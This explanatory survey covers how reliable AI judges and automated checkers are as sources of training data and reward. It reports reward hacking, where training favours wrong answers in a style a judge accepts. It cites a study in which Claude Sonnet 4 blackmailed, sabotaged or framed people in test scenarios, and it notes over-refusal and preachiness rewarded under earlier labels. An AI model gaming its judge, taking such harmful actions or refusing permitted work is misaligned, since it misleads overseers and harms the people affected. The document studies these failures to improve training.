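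Suppose a developer filters samples with the judge from before (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.2), trains a model to reproduce exactly what passed, samples from that model and repeats. If the judge's errors are random each time, every round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 4.5. If 5% of the original samples are correct, the share rises to 19% after one round, then to 52%, 83% and 96%.

Now suppose the judge always gives the same answer the same verdict. The first round still brings the share of correct answers to 19%, but later rounds leave it there because the judge has already accepted every remaining answer and will accept them all again. On these answers, the judge's TPR and FPR are both 1, so its J falls to zero.

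Real verifiers are often closer to this second case. A test suite that misses a bug will miss it every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested how this affects training in a preregistered experiment, with the main analyses fixed before the data existed. One group of runs trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python tasks with their original tests, about three per task. The other group used the same tasks with a much stricter set of around a hundred tests per task.

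The weak tests did very little harm. On new problems, models trained with the strict tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher than those trained with the weak tests, and a gap above 0.75 points is unlikely. Yet about 15% of the programs that earned a reward under the weak tests failed the strict ones. Close to half of these programs were wrong, and the others failed for reasons such as faults in the strict tests.

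Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that the share of wrong answers will shrink, because the weak tests still had a positive J overall. In Zhang's experiment, the share stayed flat for two of the three model families and fell slightly for the third. Repeated errors should produce a roughly flat share, because a wrong program that always passes earns the same reward as a right one.

The wrong programs were also concentrated in a few tasks. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. On tasks where this happened at all, 46% of rewarded programs during training were false positives, compared with 2% on the others. A J averaged over the whole dataset would hide this. (The models were small and the tasks short, so larger models might behave differently.)

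Cai and colleagues got a worse result when the verifier's errors depended on the answer's format. Their artificial verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats but 45% in others, such as decimals or answers without the requested box. J was therefore 0.75 or 0.35, well above zero in both cases, but training still lowered a small Qwen model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%.

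A positive J is thus no guarantee once errors depend on content. In this case, however, a fairly simple correction rescued the training. It replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, an accepted answer gets a reward of about 1.14 and a rejected one about −0.29. Good answers then average exactly 1 and bad ones 0, as with a perfect verifier. GRPO's usual rescaling would cancel this change, so Cai and colleagues use the corrected rewards directly in the update. The model reached 31.2%, so the verdicts evidently still contained useful information. The correction needs estimates of both error rates, and because it divides by J, it becomes very noisy when the verifier is close to chance.

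### How training exploits a judge

A correct program nearly always passed Zhang's weak tests, so a wrong program could at best tie with it. But a judge may accept some kinds of wrong answer more often than right ones, and training will then favour those wrong answers.

Take the same judge, with a hit rate of 30%, and split the wrong answers into two kinds. Most are plainly wrong, and the judge accepts 16% of them. One in twenty is wrong but written in a style the judge likes, and it accepts 96% of those. Its overall FPR is still 0.2. Now repeat the cycle of filtering and retraining, with fresh verdicts each time:

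| Rounds of training | Correct answers | FPR | J | Answers the judge accepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.70 | 41% |
| 2 | 83% | 0.68 | 0.22 | 86% |
| 4 | 87% | 0.95 | −0.05 | 91% |
| 34 | 49% | 0.96 | −0.06 | 93% |

The judge never changes, but training removes the errors the judge can detect and leaves the ones it can't, so its FPR on the current model's answers rises. After four rounds, J is negative and the answers start to get worse. The acceptance rate keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

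The preferred style can be very shallow. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which judges, including GPT-4o, accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with "Let's solve this problem step by step". A model in training could easily produce a phrase like this by chance and then learn to use it everywhere.

Their own experiments compared a judge with a rule-based checker as the source of reward. All four models they trained had lower average scores with the judge than with the rules. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score rose from 25.2% to 41.1% with the rules and to 29.6% with the judge. Llama-3.2-3B's rose from 12.6% to 15.9% with the rules but fell to 8.7% with the judge. That fall is consistent with the model exploiting the judge, though a judge that was poor from the start could also have caused it.

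Rule-based checkers err in the opposite direction, by rejecting correct answers. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis of a mathematics dataset in which over 38% of the responses that a rule-based checker had marked wrong were correct. The checker had often rejected them because the answer had an unexpected format. Such errors waste good answers, but they give the model much less to exploit.

A measurement of J made before training can therefore go out of date. The remedy is to repeatedly sample from the current model and compare the judge's verdicts on those samples with trusted labels. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits how far training can shift the model toward a rare style.

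### Two judges and shared errors

Another defence is to require two judges to agree. If each has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.2, and their errors are independent, both accept a bad candidate with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and a good one with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Adding the second judge removes four fifths of the bad candidates that the first would accept, which is worth losing a tenth of the good ones.

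| Judges | TPR | FPR | Precision at 30% hit rate | Precision at 5% hit rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.90 | 0.20 | 66% | 19% |
| Two, independent errors | 0.81 | 0.04 | 90% | 52% |
| Two, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 75% | 27% |
| Two, identical errors | 0.90 | 0.20 | 66% | 19% |

If both judges make the same errors, the second adds nothing. When the correlation between their errors is 0.5, most of the benefit on the harder task is lost. Asking one judge many times, as Banerjee and colleagues did to get 32 votes per pair, only averages out the random part of its errors. If something about a bad answer consistently leads the judge to choose it, all 32 votes will be wrong.

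Some evidence suggests that models from different developers share weaknesses. Zhang measured how often wrong programs passed the weak tests for each Python task, and these rates correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 across three model families. The untrained models sometimes made the same mistakes, though Zhang describes this as a minority pattern.

Zhang also had two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, judge programs without running them, and measured how often each scored a correct program above a wrong one that had passed the weak tests. Chance is 50%. When the wrong programs came from the small trained models, DeepSeek did this 89% of the time and MiMo 79%. When the two large models had written the wrong programs, the rate was between 59% and 64% for every combination of judge and author, so using the other company's model as the judge didn't help.

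This doesn't directly measure whether the judges failed on the same programs, and it covers only two models and one benchmark. Still, it suggests that developers may not be able to rely on one strong model to check another, and that an FPR measured on a weak generator's mistakes may be much lower than the FPR on a strong generator's.

The same results are relevant to *self-preference*, the tendency of a judge to favour its own output. Each judge did slightly better than the other on programs it had written itself, by 2.5 points for DeepSeek and 4.8 for MiMo, but both gaps were within the margin of error. When Zhang told the judges who had written the code, DeepSeek became relatively harsher on its own wrong programs if the claim was true, while MiMo showed no detectable change.

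Other studies that Zhang summarises disagree. One from 2025 found that disguising who wrote an answer reduced self-preference, but that self-preference returned when the answers were disguised further. In 2026, one team found that models were more lenient towards actions that a conversation's format presented as their own. Another team that year found no detectable self-preference when models judged revisions that a program had already checked. Self-preference probably depends on the task, and may be weaker where there is a definite right answer. A developer can avoid the problem by using a judge from a different model family, but that doesn't remove errors that both families share.

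Shared errors can also distort the measurement of a judge. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people supplied the reference labels for 15 of the 54 parts of one benchmark, and a model tuned to match human scores supplied the other 39. The researchers point out that on most of the benchmark they are therefore measuring the judge's agreement with another model. If both models accept the same bad answers, the judge's measured false positive rate will be too low.

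### When a judge doesn't know the answer

*No Free Labels* (2025) studied how well models judge answers to questions they can't answer correctly themselves, using human correctness labels for 1,200 model responses and a new set of finance questions. According to a summary by *Enterprise AI Analysis*, the models graded these answers poorly. Giving them a high-quality reference answer written by a person greatly improved their agreement with human graders and reduced self-preference.

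A judge model that is given a reference answer only has to check whether a response matches it. For example, it can grade a response about taking ibuprofen with warfarin by comparing it with a text that explains the risk, even if it doesn't know whether the combination is safe. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), judges received the correct answer in their prompt and agreed with a human annotator on 98% of questions with a single answer and 99.3% of those with several. These were short factual questions, so the comparison was about as easy as it can be.

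Polish public procurement law is a harder case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for the board that hears procurement appeals. The models averaged below 40% on substance, and another model's marks for their work differed substantially from the human examiners' marks. The examiners also noted that fluent, professional writing could mask serious errors in logic.

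If the judge and the generator have similar knowledge, a judge without a reference is therefore likely to be least reliable on questions that are also too hard for the generator. The hit rate is lowest on those questions, so precision depends most on a low FPR there. A developer with a limited budget for expert time gets more from it by having experts write one good reference per question than by having them grade responses one at a time, because a judge can use the same reference for any number of responses. This works best when correct responses are similar enough for one reference to cover them.

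### Checkers written by models

A model can also write a program to check the data. The program runs like an external check and always gives the same verdict on the same input, but its rules still come from a model's interpretation of what the task requires.

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 19 models could write such checkers for 222 tasks, including customer-service requests and software fixes. Each model saw the instructions and the environment but not the 4,993 hidden test cases, which included unusual correct solutions and deliberate attempts to fool a checker. The score is J as a percentage, with missing verdicts counted as errors.

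Scores ranged from 10.6 to 62.1. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored highest, and its checkers accepted 67.4% of valid solutions and rejected 94.6% of invalid ones. Every model's checkers were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones, and no model's checkers accepted more than 70.2% of the valid solutions.

When filtering, it is better to reject some correct examples than to accept incorrect ones. Astra's J of 0.62 is lower than the 0.70 of the judge in the earlier examples, but its FPR is at most 5.4%. At a 5% hit rate, its precision would be about 40%, compared with the judge's 19%.

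In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed, 88% to 96% of the false rejections also came from checkers that rejected every solution to their task, good or bad. Such a checker puts no bad examples into a dataset and gives GRPO no training signal. But it silently removes the whole task, so a developer who doesn't notice may end up with a dataset that covers only tasks whose checkers work.

One checker for a banking task had a list of permitted operations that left out a harmless query that looks up a customer's past disputes. All nine valid solutions used that query, so the checker rejected them. The model had tested the checker before submitting it, but its trial solution didn't use the query and failed for a different reason. In other cases the tests passed because the model tried only solutions that fit its mistaken assumption, so more tests of the same kind would not have exposed the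 problem.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a model should trace every condition in its checker back to the task's instructions and test the checker on solutions that differ in ways the instructions allow. They haven't yet measured how much this helps. A developer can at least run each checker on a solution known to be correct, to catch any that reject everything.

The checks that came with the original tasks had faults too. Yin and colleagues discarded 45 of their initial 267 tasks because of defects in the source material, mostly in the checks. In 35 of the 45, the program that read the test results had counted skipped tests as passes.

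## Whether checking is easier than producing

Developers often want to use a model as a judge on tasks where its own answers would make poor training data. The usual argument that this can work has three steps:

1. Many tasks are easier to check than to do.
2. Language models share this asymmetry, so they recognise good answers more reliably than they write them.
3. A model can therefore supervise work that it couldn't reliably produce.

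Sudoku is the standard example of a task that is easier to check than to do. Solving a puzzle can take an hour of trial and error, but checking a finished grid only means looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. Computer science generalizes this contrast with two classes of problems: P, which a computer can solve quickly, and NP, whose solutions it can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that some NP problems are outside P, although nobody has proved it. But every NP problem has a quick check by definition, so the theory gives no evidence of how many real tasks have one.

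### The dispute over the general claim

In his 2022 essay *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, called it "a very general principle" that evaluation is easier than generation. OpenAI planned to have AI systems do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. If Leike was right, people could judge that research even when they couldn't have produced it.

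In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei adds the example of a website such as Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to build, though anyone can quickly see whether it works. His "verifier's law" is that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He counts a task as easy to verify if its answers are objectively right or wrong and if the check takes seconds, can run on many answers at once, correlates closely with actual quality, and can rank answers as well as pass or fail them.

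Wei doesn't think checking is easier than producing for every task. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientific hypothesis that took a minute to propose may take years to test. He also points out that preparation can make checking easier. For example, a competition problem becomes easy to grade once somebody has written the answer key.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that verification is not generally easier than generation. Computer science has both examples and counterexamples. Anyone can write a program that prints one line and stops, but no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop. Everyday counterexamples came up at Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*: encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature.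 Leike replied that what matters is whether checking is easier for the work people care about, and he claimed that it is for academic research, including alignment research.

Another objection is that training may remove the asymmetry. A commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, another of Leike's posts, argued that if developers optimise for alignment strategies that look promising to a reviewer, they also reward strategies that fool the reviewer. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. Someone replied that how serious this problem is for alignment research is very unclear. Others have pointed out that if people can't evaluate alignment proposals, they can't recognise a good proposal from a person either. But reviewers might still evaluate proposals from people well and do badly with proposals that a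 capable model has tuned to get a high score.

Wentworth seems to be right about the general claim, so Leike's narrower claim has to be settled case by case. A later talk on automating alignment takes that approach, arguing that some parts of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others. Leike has left open how much easier evaluation is without real-world feedback, for instance whether judging code is easier than writing it for someone who can't run the code. Zhang's judges in 2026 couldn't run the code, and they did only slightly better than chance when strong models had written the wrong programs.

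### Models that write well and check badly

Even if people find a task easier to check than to do, a language model may not. *The Generative AI Paradox* (West et al., 2023) proposes that models learn to generate more effectively than they learn to understand, because developers train them directly to reproduce expert-looking text. People usually have to understand such text before they can write it.

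"The Generative AI Paradox" compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 language datasets. Each task had one version that required writing an answer and another that required picking the correct answer from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models did better than people at writing answers but worse at picking them.

GPT-4's accuracy at picking the right answer depended heavily on how obviously wrong the other options were. On a summarization dataset, it chose the right summary every time when the alternatives were clearly off topic, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were consistently accurate in both cases.

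Both comparisons are with people, so these results don't show that models are worse at checking than at writing. Checking could be easier than writing for a model and easier still for people. In the same study's image tests, the models that picked images were right more often than the model that generated them. The summarization result is a more serious problem for the idea that a model can supervise its own work, because a capable generator's errors tend to be subtle.

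### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the question into something a developer can measure. Let Q(f) be the average quality of the answers from a generator f. A verifier g scores the answers, and the developer gives more weight to those with higher scores. The simplest weighting keeps answers above a threshold and drops the rest. The *generation-verification gap* is

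gap(f, g) = Q(f, reweighted by g) − Q(f)

For a judge that accepts or rejects answers to a single prompt, this is the precision of the accepted answers minus the hit rate h. A little algebra turns it into

gap = h × (1 − h) × J / a

where J is Youden's index and a is the share of answers the judge accepts. The gains in the earlier filtering example, 36 percentage points at a 30% hit rate and 14 at a 5% hit rate, are gaps in this sense.

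By this formula, a judge is useful if it accepts the generator's correct answers more often than its incorrect ones, even if checking isn't generally easier than writing. A judge that is excellent at spotting errors in general can still have no gap if it misses the errors this generator makes.

Song and colleagues give three conditions for a model to improve by judging its own answers:

- The answers must vary in quality. If they are all right or all wrong, h × (1 − h) is zero.
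- The judge's scores must carry information about quality. If J is zero, so is the gap.
- Training must reproduce the quality of the reweighted answers. If the new model falls short of it by ε, the improvement is at least the gap minus ε.

They also define a *relative gap*, which divides the gap on each prompt by the room for improvement. The 36-point gain above is 51% of the 70 points available, and the 14-point gain is 15% of the 95 available. A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one point, and its remaining errors are probably hard to spot, so even a very good judge would look useless if measured by the plain gap.

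### What models gain from judging themselves

Song and colleagues tested *base models* (pre-trained but not post-trained) from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Each model wrote 128 answers to each prompt and then judged each answer. In the multiple-choice method, its score for an answer was the probability it gave to the word "Correct". In other methods, it reasoned before giving a score or verdict, or compared answers in a knockout tournament. Most tests used GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems.

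Small models such as Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B solved some of the problems but gained from almost none of the methods. In one comparison, though, multiple choice raised Qwen-2 0.5B's accuracy by 3.4 points. Medium and large models always gained when they reasoned before judging, but multiple choice sometimes failed even for a 32-billion-parameter model.

For some methods, including reasoned scores, the relative gap grew steadily as pre-training compute increased. Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The plain gap didn't follow this trend.

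They also paired different models as generator and judge. A stronger judge widened the gap, and a stronger generator narrowed it, presumably because its errors were harder to detect. Using a small model to judge a large one would take little compute, but it didn't reliably produce a positive gap in these tests.

Two other tasks gave very different results. One was Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The researchers expected no gap there, because a model that never learned a fact has little to check an answer against. The other was a set of 288 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, where checking should be much easier than solving. The table gives accuracy before filtering and the gap in percentage points for three Qwen-2 models. The gaps for the factual questions come from a multiple-choice judge.

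| Model size | Factual accuracy | Factual gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | 13.9% | 0.0 | 0.6% | 0.0 |
| 7B | 29.1% | 0.8 | 2.1% | −0.1 |
| 72B | 41.5% | 0.3 | 8.8% | 17.0 |

On Sudoku, filtering nearly tripled the largest model's accuracy and did nothing for the smaller ones. In the other model families, also, only models with around 70 billion parameters gained much. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a grid still takes some reasoning, and that pre-training text contains many examples of people checking mathematics but few of people checking Sudoku. They proposed this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. Whether or not it is right, a task that is much easier to check than to solve in theory can be no easier to check for a particular model.

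Repeating the process helped only briefly. When Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters trained on their own filtered answers to GSM8K, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for every size. With the multiple-choice judge, it was nearly gone after one round.

The answers also became less varied. After more rounds of training, a small set of sampled answers was more likely to include a correct one, but a large set was less likely to. Song and colleagues think the judge may fail to recognise some rare correct answers, so training settles on wrong answers to those questions. This would shrink the gap as the formula implies, because h × (1 − h) approaches zero as a model's answers to each question become all right or all wrong.

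Some of the apparent improvement came from formatting rather than judging. After one round, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models improved by more than the gap, because they had learned to put their answers in the format the benchmark required. A developer who measured only accuracy before and after training would have credited the judge with the extra improvement.

Combining verification methods worked better than using one. For Qwen-2 72B, the best single method added 2.5 points, while requiring answers to pass all three checks (multiple choice, a reasoned verdict and a reasoned score) added 3.7. A developer can get partly independent verdicts from one model by asking it in different ways.

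### Three kinds of gap

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, argue that researchers have used one name for at least three different things.

| Kind of gap | Example | Can researchers measure it objectively? | Can they trace it to particular training data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factual | Recognising a name on a list is easier than recalling it | Yes | Yes |
| Computational | Checking a Sudoku is easier than solving it | Yes | Hardly, because the skill draws on many scattered examples |
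| Aesthetic | Recognising great prose is easier than writing it | No | Probably even less |

The gaps also have different causes. A computational gap comes from the structure of the problem. A factual gap arises because a yes-or-no answer takes one decision, while recalling a name takes a sequence of tokens, any of which can be wrong. For aesthetic gaps, some evidence suggests that models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. Evidence for one kind of gap is therefore weak evidence for another. For example, a model that checks Sudoku well may have no advantage in judging whether a drug interaction is real.

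### Recognising a fact before recalling it

To find out how factual gaps arise, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts that couldn't have been in models' earlier training data, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote each fact in ten different ways and fine-tuned eight open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on these sentences. After each pass through the data, they tested whether the models could name the cure, accept the right cure and reject a wrong one.

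All eight models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. At some points in training, a model could verify facts well above chance but recall almost none of them. Recall usually caught up with more training, although one small model, Phi-4 Mini, kept a gap throughout. The training loss, which developers normally watch, fell smoothly and did not show when the gap opened or closed.

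After further training on unrelated facts, the models' recall of the fictional facts collapsed, while verification declined more slowly and levelled off at a higher accuracy. A model can therefore still recognise facts it can no longer state.

After the models were trained on sentences that replaced an old answer with a new one, they generated only the new answer, but when asked to verify, they accepted both. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. It is likely to be a problem in practice because new information rarely comes with an explicit statement that the old information is wrong. If the recommended dose of a drug changed, a model in this state, used as a judge, would accept training examples with either dose, even if it would generate only the new one.

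Larger commercial models showed milder versions of these patterns. Davidson and colleagues asked models from OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 families about closing prices of the S&P 500 stock index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. The models were bad at both recalling and verifying facts that had little coverage in public text, and good at both when coverage was extensive. For facts with moderate coverage, they were better at verifying than recalling.

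GPT 5.4 gave the right score for NBA games from around 2013 half the time. When checking scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones, for a J of 0.68. Asking these models to reason for longer did not close the gap between producing and checking. The gap was wider in smaller models distilled from larger ones, which lost more of the ability to reject false statements than of the ability to accept true ones. A small distilled judge could therefore have a high false positive rate on facts.

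### Why the two results on facts differ

Song and colleagues found almost no gap between how well models check facts and how well they produce them, while Davidson and colleagues found a gap in every model they trained. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the two teams asked the judge to check different things.

In the Natural Questions test, a model judged its own answers. A model that wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia will tend to accept that answer when checking it. Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers, which the model had no particular reason to accept. If GPT 5.4 judged its own guesses about NBA scores as accurately as it judged the supplied ones, filtering would raise the share of correct scores from 50% to 87%. It would probably judge its own guesses less accurately, because it guesses the scores it rates most plausible.

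The measures also differ. Song and colleagues measured how much filtering improves a set of answers, which it can do only if some of them are correct. If a model recognises a fact but never recalls it, there are no correct answers to keep, so its gap on that question is zero by this measure but large by Davidson and colleagues' measure.

The gap also seems to depend on how often the model has been exposed to each fact, since Davidson and colleagues found it at intermediate levels of exposure. A general question set may contain many facts that a model knows thoroughly and many that it has rarely been exposed to, and neither group would add much to the average gap. Nobody seems to have tested this on Natural Questions. Another difference is that Song and colleagues used base models, while Davidson and colleagues asked their models to reason before answering.

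If this explanation is right, a model's ability to recognise facts should help most when the candidates come from another source, such as a different model. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether this ability improves training data.

### Writing a checker instead of an answer

A developer can also use a computational gap by asking a model to write a program that checks answers. In He, Weir and colleagues (2026), *RESYN*, the model writes one program that generates puzzles and another that checks whether a proposed solution is correct, so it never has to solve the training problems itself.

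He and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, an Anthropic model from 2024, write eight kinds of puzzle for each of about 100 topics, such as graph colouring and scheduling. The same model then judged the code and the wording of the questions, and revised the failures once. The researchers also dropped any puzzle that didn't get harder as its difficulty setting went up. This removed puzzles that the model never solved, which should catch checkers that reject every answer. The researchers used the remaining 418 kinds of puzzle to produce about 16,000 training problems.

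Reinforcement learning on these problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, from 65.9% to 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, and from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K. On a harder successor to Big-Bench Hard, accuracy rose from 11.2% to 14.3%, though always giving each task's most common answer would score 13.1%. Claude proposed some of the topics after seeing sample problems from Big-Bench Hard, which may have contributed to the gain on that benchmark.

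To see whether the checkers were responsible, He and colleagues compared three sources of reward:

| Source of reward | Big-Bench Hard | Harder successor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A checker that the model wrote | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| An answer key from code that the model wrote and ran | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| An answer key from the model's own reasoning | 68.8% | 14.3% |

In the table, using code instead of the model's reasoning made a large difference on Big-Bench Hard, but using a checker instead of an answer key made almost none. On the harder benchmark, all three did about equally well. He and colleagues take these results as support for the idea that checkers give better supervision than solutions, which is a broader claim than the table supports.

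The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate checking from solving. One of the sample puzzles asks for the path through a grid with the lowest total weight, and its checker solves the puzzle with a standard algorithm and compares the result with the model's answer. A checker like this is useful because the puzzle is easy for a conventional program but hard for a language model.

The variety of puzzles mattered about as much as the use of code. With the total held at about 16,000 problems, a model trained on 400 kinds of puzzle scored 75.2% on Big-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 kinds and 71.2% for 25.

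### Why reinforcement learning might need a gap

Most of these experiments start with a model that can already judge, but in RLHF a developer first trains a reward model on people's preferences. It is surprising that this helps, because the reward model can't contain more information about those preferences than the data it learned from, and using it to score new answers during reinforcement learning adds no new human judgments. A developer could skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs, as DPO does.

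*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward model produces the same model as fitting the preference pairs directly. In a simplified version of reinforcement learning that rewards variety, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the answer's reward, so the difference between two answers' log-probabilities equals the difference between their rewards. A model that fits the preference pairs directly learns the same differences. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that reward models and generators can represent the same set of preferences.

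In practice, reinforcement learning does better. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* reports summarization tests with small, open Pythia models. After the 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained with DPO, GPT-4o preferred its summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time. The researchers then had this model write new summaries, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same human preferences, and ran DPO again on the best and worst. This raised the win rate to 59.3%, while a second pass of DPO over the original pairs raised it to only 52.2%.

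Swamy and colleagues explain this with a generation-verification gap. If a simple rule can describe good answers, a reward model can learn the rule from fairly little data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among generators that do well by that rule, while direct training searches among all possible generators. In a maze, for example, you can judge a route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find one you need to know which way to turn at every junction.

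Their experiments support this. Reward models much smaller than the generator picked good summaries about as well as reward models of the generator's size, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the new summaries barely helped, so the benefit didn't come just from having more examples.

The later version also tests the prediction that the benefit of reinforcement learning should disappear when checking an answer is no easier than producing it. When the task was to write two-word summaries, which should be about as hard to write as to judge, the extra round of training raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In another test, the reward measured word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A judge could score answers perfectly only if it knew the reference, and then it could produce a perfect answer by copying it.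 In that test, the extra round changed the overlap score from 0.354 to 0.352.

Both results fit the explanation, but shortening the summaries or changing the reward alters more than the size of the gap. The models were also small, and every test used summarization. If the explanation holds more widely, a developer with a limited number of human preferences should use them to train a verifier, then train the model against that verifier with reinforcement learning. The advantage of this approach should also grow on longer tasks that need more planning, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

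## AI feedback in place of human preference labels

A test can show that a program is wrong, and a drug leaflet can show that an answer about the drug is wrong, but no such reference exists for whether an answer is tactful, clear or harmless. An AI judge has to apply a standard for these qualities, and a developer can measure its accuracy only against people who apply the same standard. A false positive rate for harmlessness therefore always depends on whose labels the developer uses. If those people had poor instructions, a judge that agrees with them perfectly makes the same mistakes.

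An AI judge needs a standard, which a developer can supply by writing general principles, training the judge on human labels, or having somebody write separate criteria for each prompt.

### The preference stage of Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, the method that Anthropic published in 2022 for its Claude models, takes its standard from written principles. Bai and colleagues began with a model that they had already fine-tuned on its own revised answers. The preference stage then works like this:

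1. The model writes two answers to a prompt that is likely to provoke harmful output.
2. A script picks one of 16 principles at random. One of them asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give.
3. The judge, a pretrained language model, receives the conversation, the principle and the two answers, labelled A and B. The script records how probable the judge finds "A" and "B" as the next token.
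4. A reward model (Bai and colleagues call it a preference model) learns to predict these verdicts.
5. Reinforcement learning makes answers with high scores more likely, exactly as in RLHF.

The AI judge labelled 182,831 pairs for harmlessness, but the reward model also learned from 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The method therefore replaced human labels only for harmlessness, where people contributed only the principles and a few worked examples in the judge's prompt.

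Bai and colleagues got much better results when they recorded probabilities in step 3 instead of only the winner, probably because the judge's confidence was a fairly good guide to how often it was right. Suppose the judge gives "A" a probability of 60% and "B" 20%. Rescaled to add up to 100%, these become 75% and 25%, and the reward model learns to score A about 1.1 higher than B. If the script recorded only that A won, training would push the gap as wide as it could.

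Letting the judge reason before it answered improved its accuracy but made it overconfident, usually giving one answer a probability close to 100%. Bai and colleagues therefore limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which caps the gap in scores at about 0.4. Without the limit, the trained model gave more extreme responses.

Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful than equally helpful RLHF models. This isn't a clean comparison of AI and human labels, though, because the standard for harmlessness also changed. The crowdworkers who provided the human harmlessness labels had simply chosen the more harmless response, often rewarding refusals such as "I can't answer that". For the final tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful response to an evasive one when both were equally harmless, so the RLHF models had been trained on an older standard than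 the one used to judge them.

The episode does show a practical advantage of AI labels. A developer who notices that the standard is wrong can rewrite a principle and rerun the judge overnight, whereas 100,000 human labels collected under bad instructions are hard to salvage. When Bai and colleagues trained their model too much, it became preachy and added reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated responses, which seemed to help.

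### What Anthropic had changed by 2026

Anthropic still trains Claude with a constitution, but the document and its uses have changed. The old one was a list of separate principles. The current one, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), mostly explains the reasons behind the behaviour Anthropic wants, though it includes a few fixed prohibitions for the highest-stakes cases. In the accompanying post, *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic says it made this change because a model that understands the reasons should cope better with situations that no rule covers.

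Besides ranking possible responses, Claude now uses the constitution to write conversations in which it is relevant, responses that follow it, and texts that teach a later model what it contains. Anthropic doesn't say how much each kind of data contributes.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why training no longer relies on preference labels alone. When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models in 2025, most of the data for helpfulness and harmlessness was ordinary chat. In tests where the model acted on its own and could blackmail an engineer, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 took such an action in 22% of cases.

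The researchers wrote similar scenarios, sampled responses, and used a judge to keep about 10,000 in which the model behaved well. Fine-tuning on these lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting responses with the reward model from RLHF worked even worse. Kutasov and colleagues think this reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such settings, which is plausible if it was trained mostly on chats.

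Changing how the model wrote the responses lowered the rate to about 3%. Extra instructions, which were removed before training, led it to explain its ethical reasoning instead of just avoiding the bad action. A judge can select only from the responses the generator produces, and here the responses that passed the judge's check for good behaviour differed a lot in how useful they were as training data.

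### Three comparisons with other data

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) directly compared AI and human labels in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, which Bai and colleagues had not done. They had a large version of Google's PaLM 2 judge pairs of answers, and trained one reward model on its judgments and another on human judgments. They then used each reward model to train a copy of a much smaller PaLM 2 model. People ranked the trained models' answers without ties or, for harmlessness, marked each answer as harmful or harmless.

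| Task | AI labels | Human labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Harmless dialogue: share of harmless answers | 88% | 76% |

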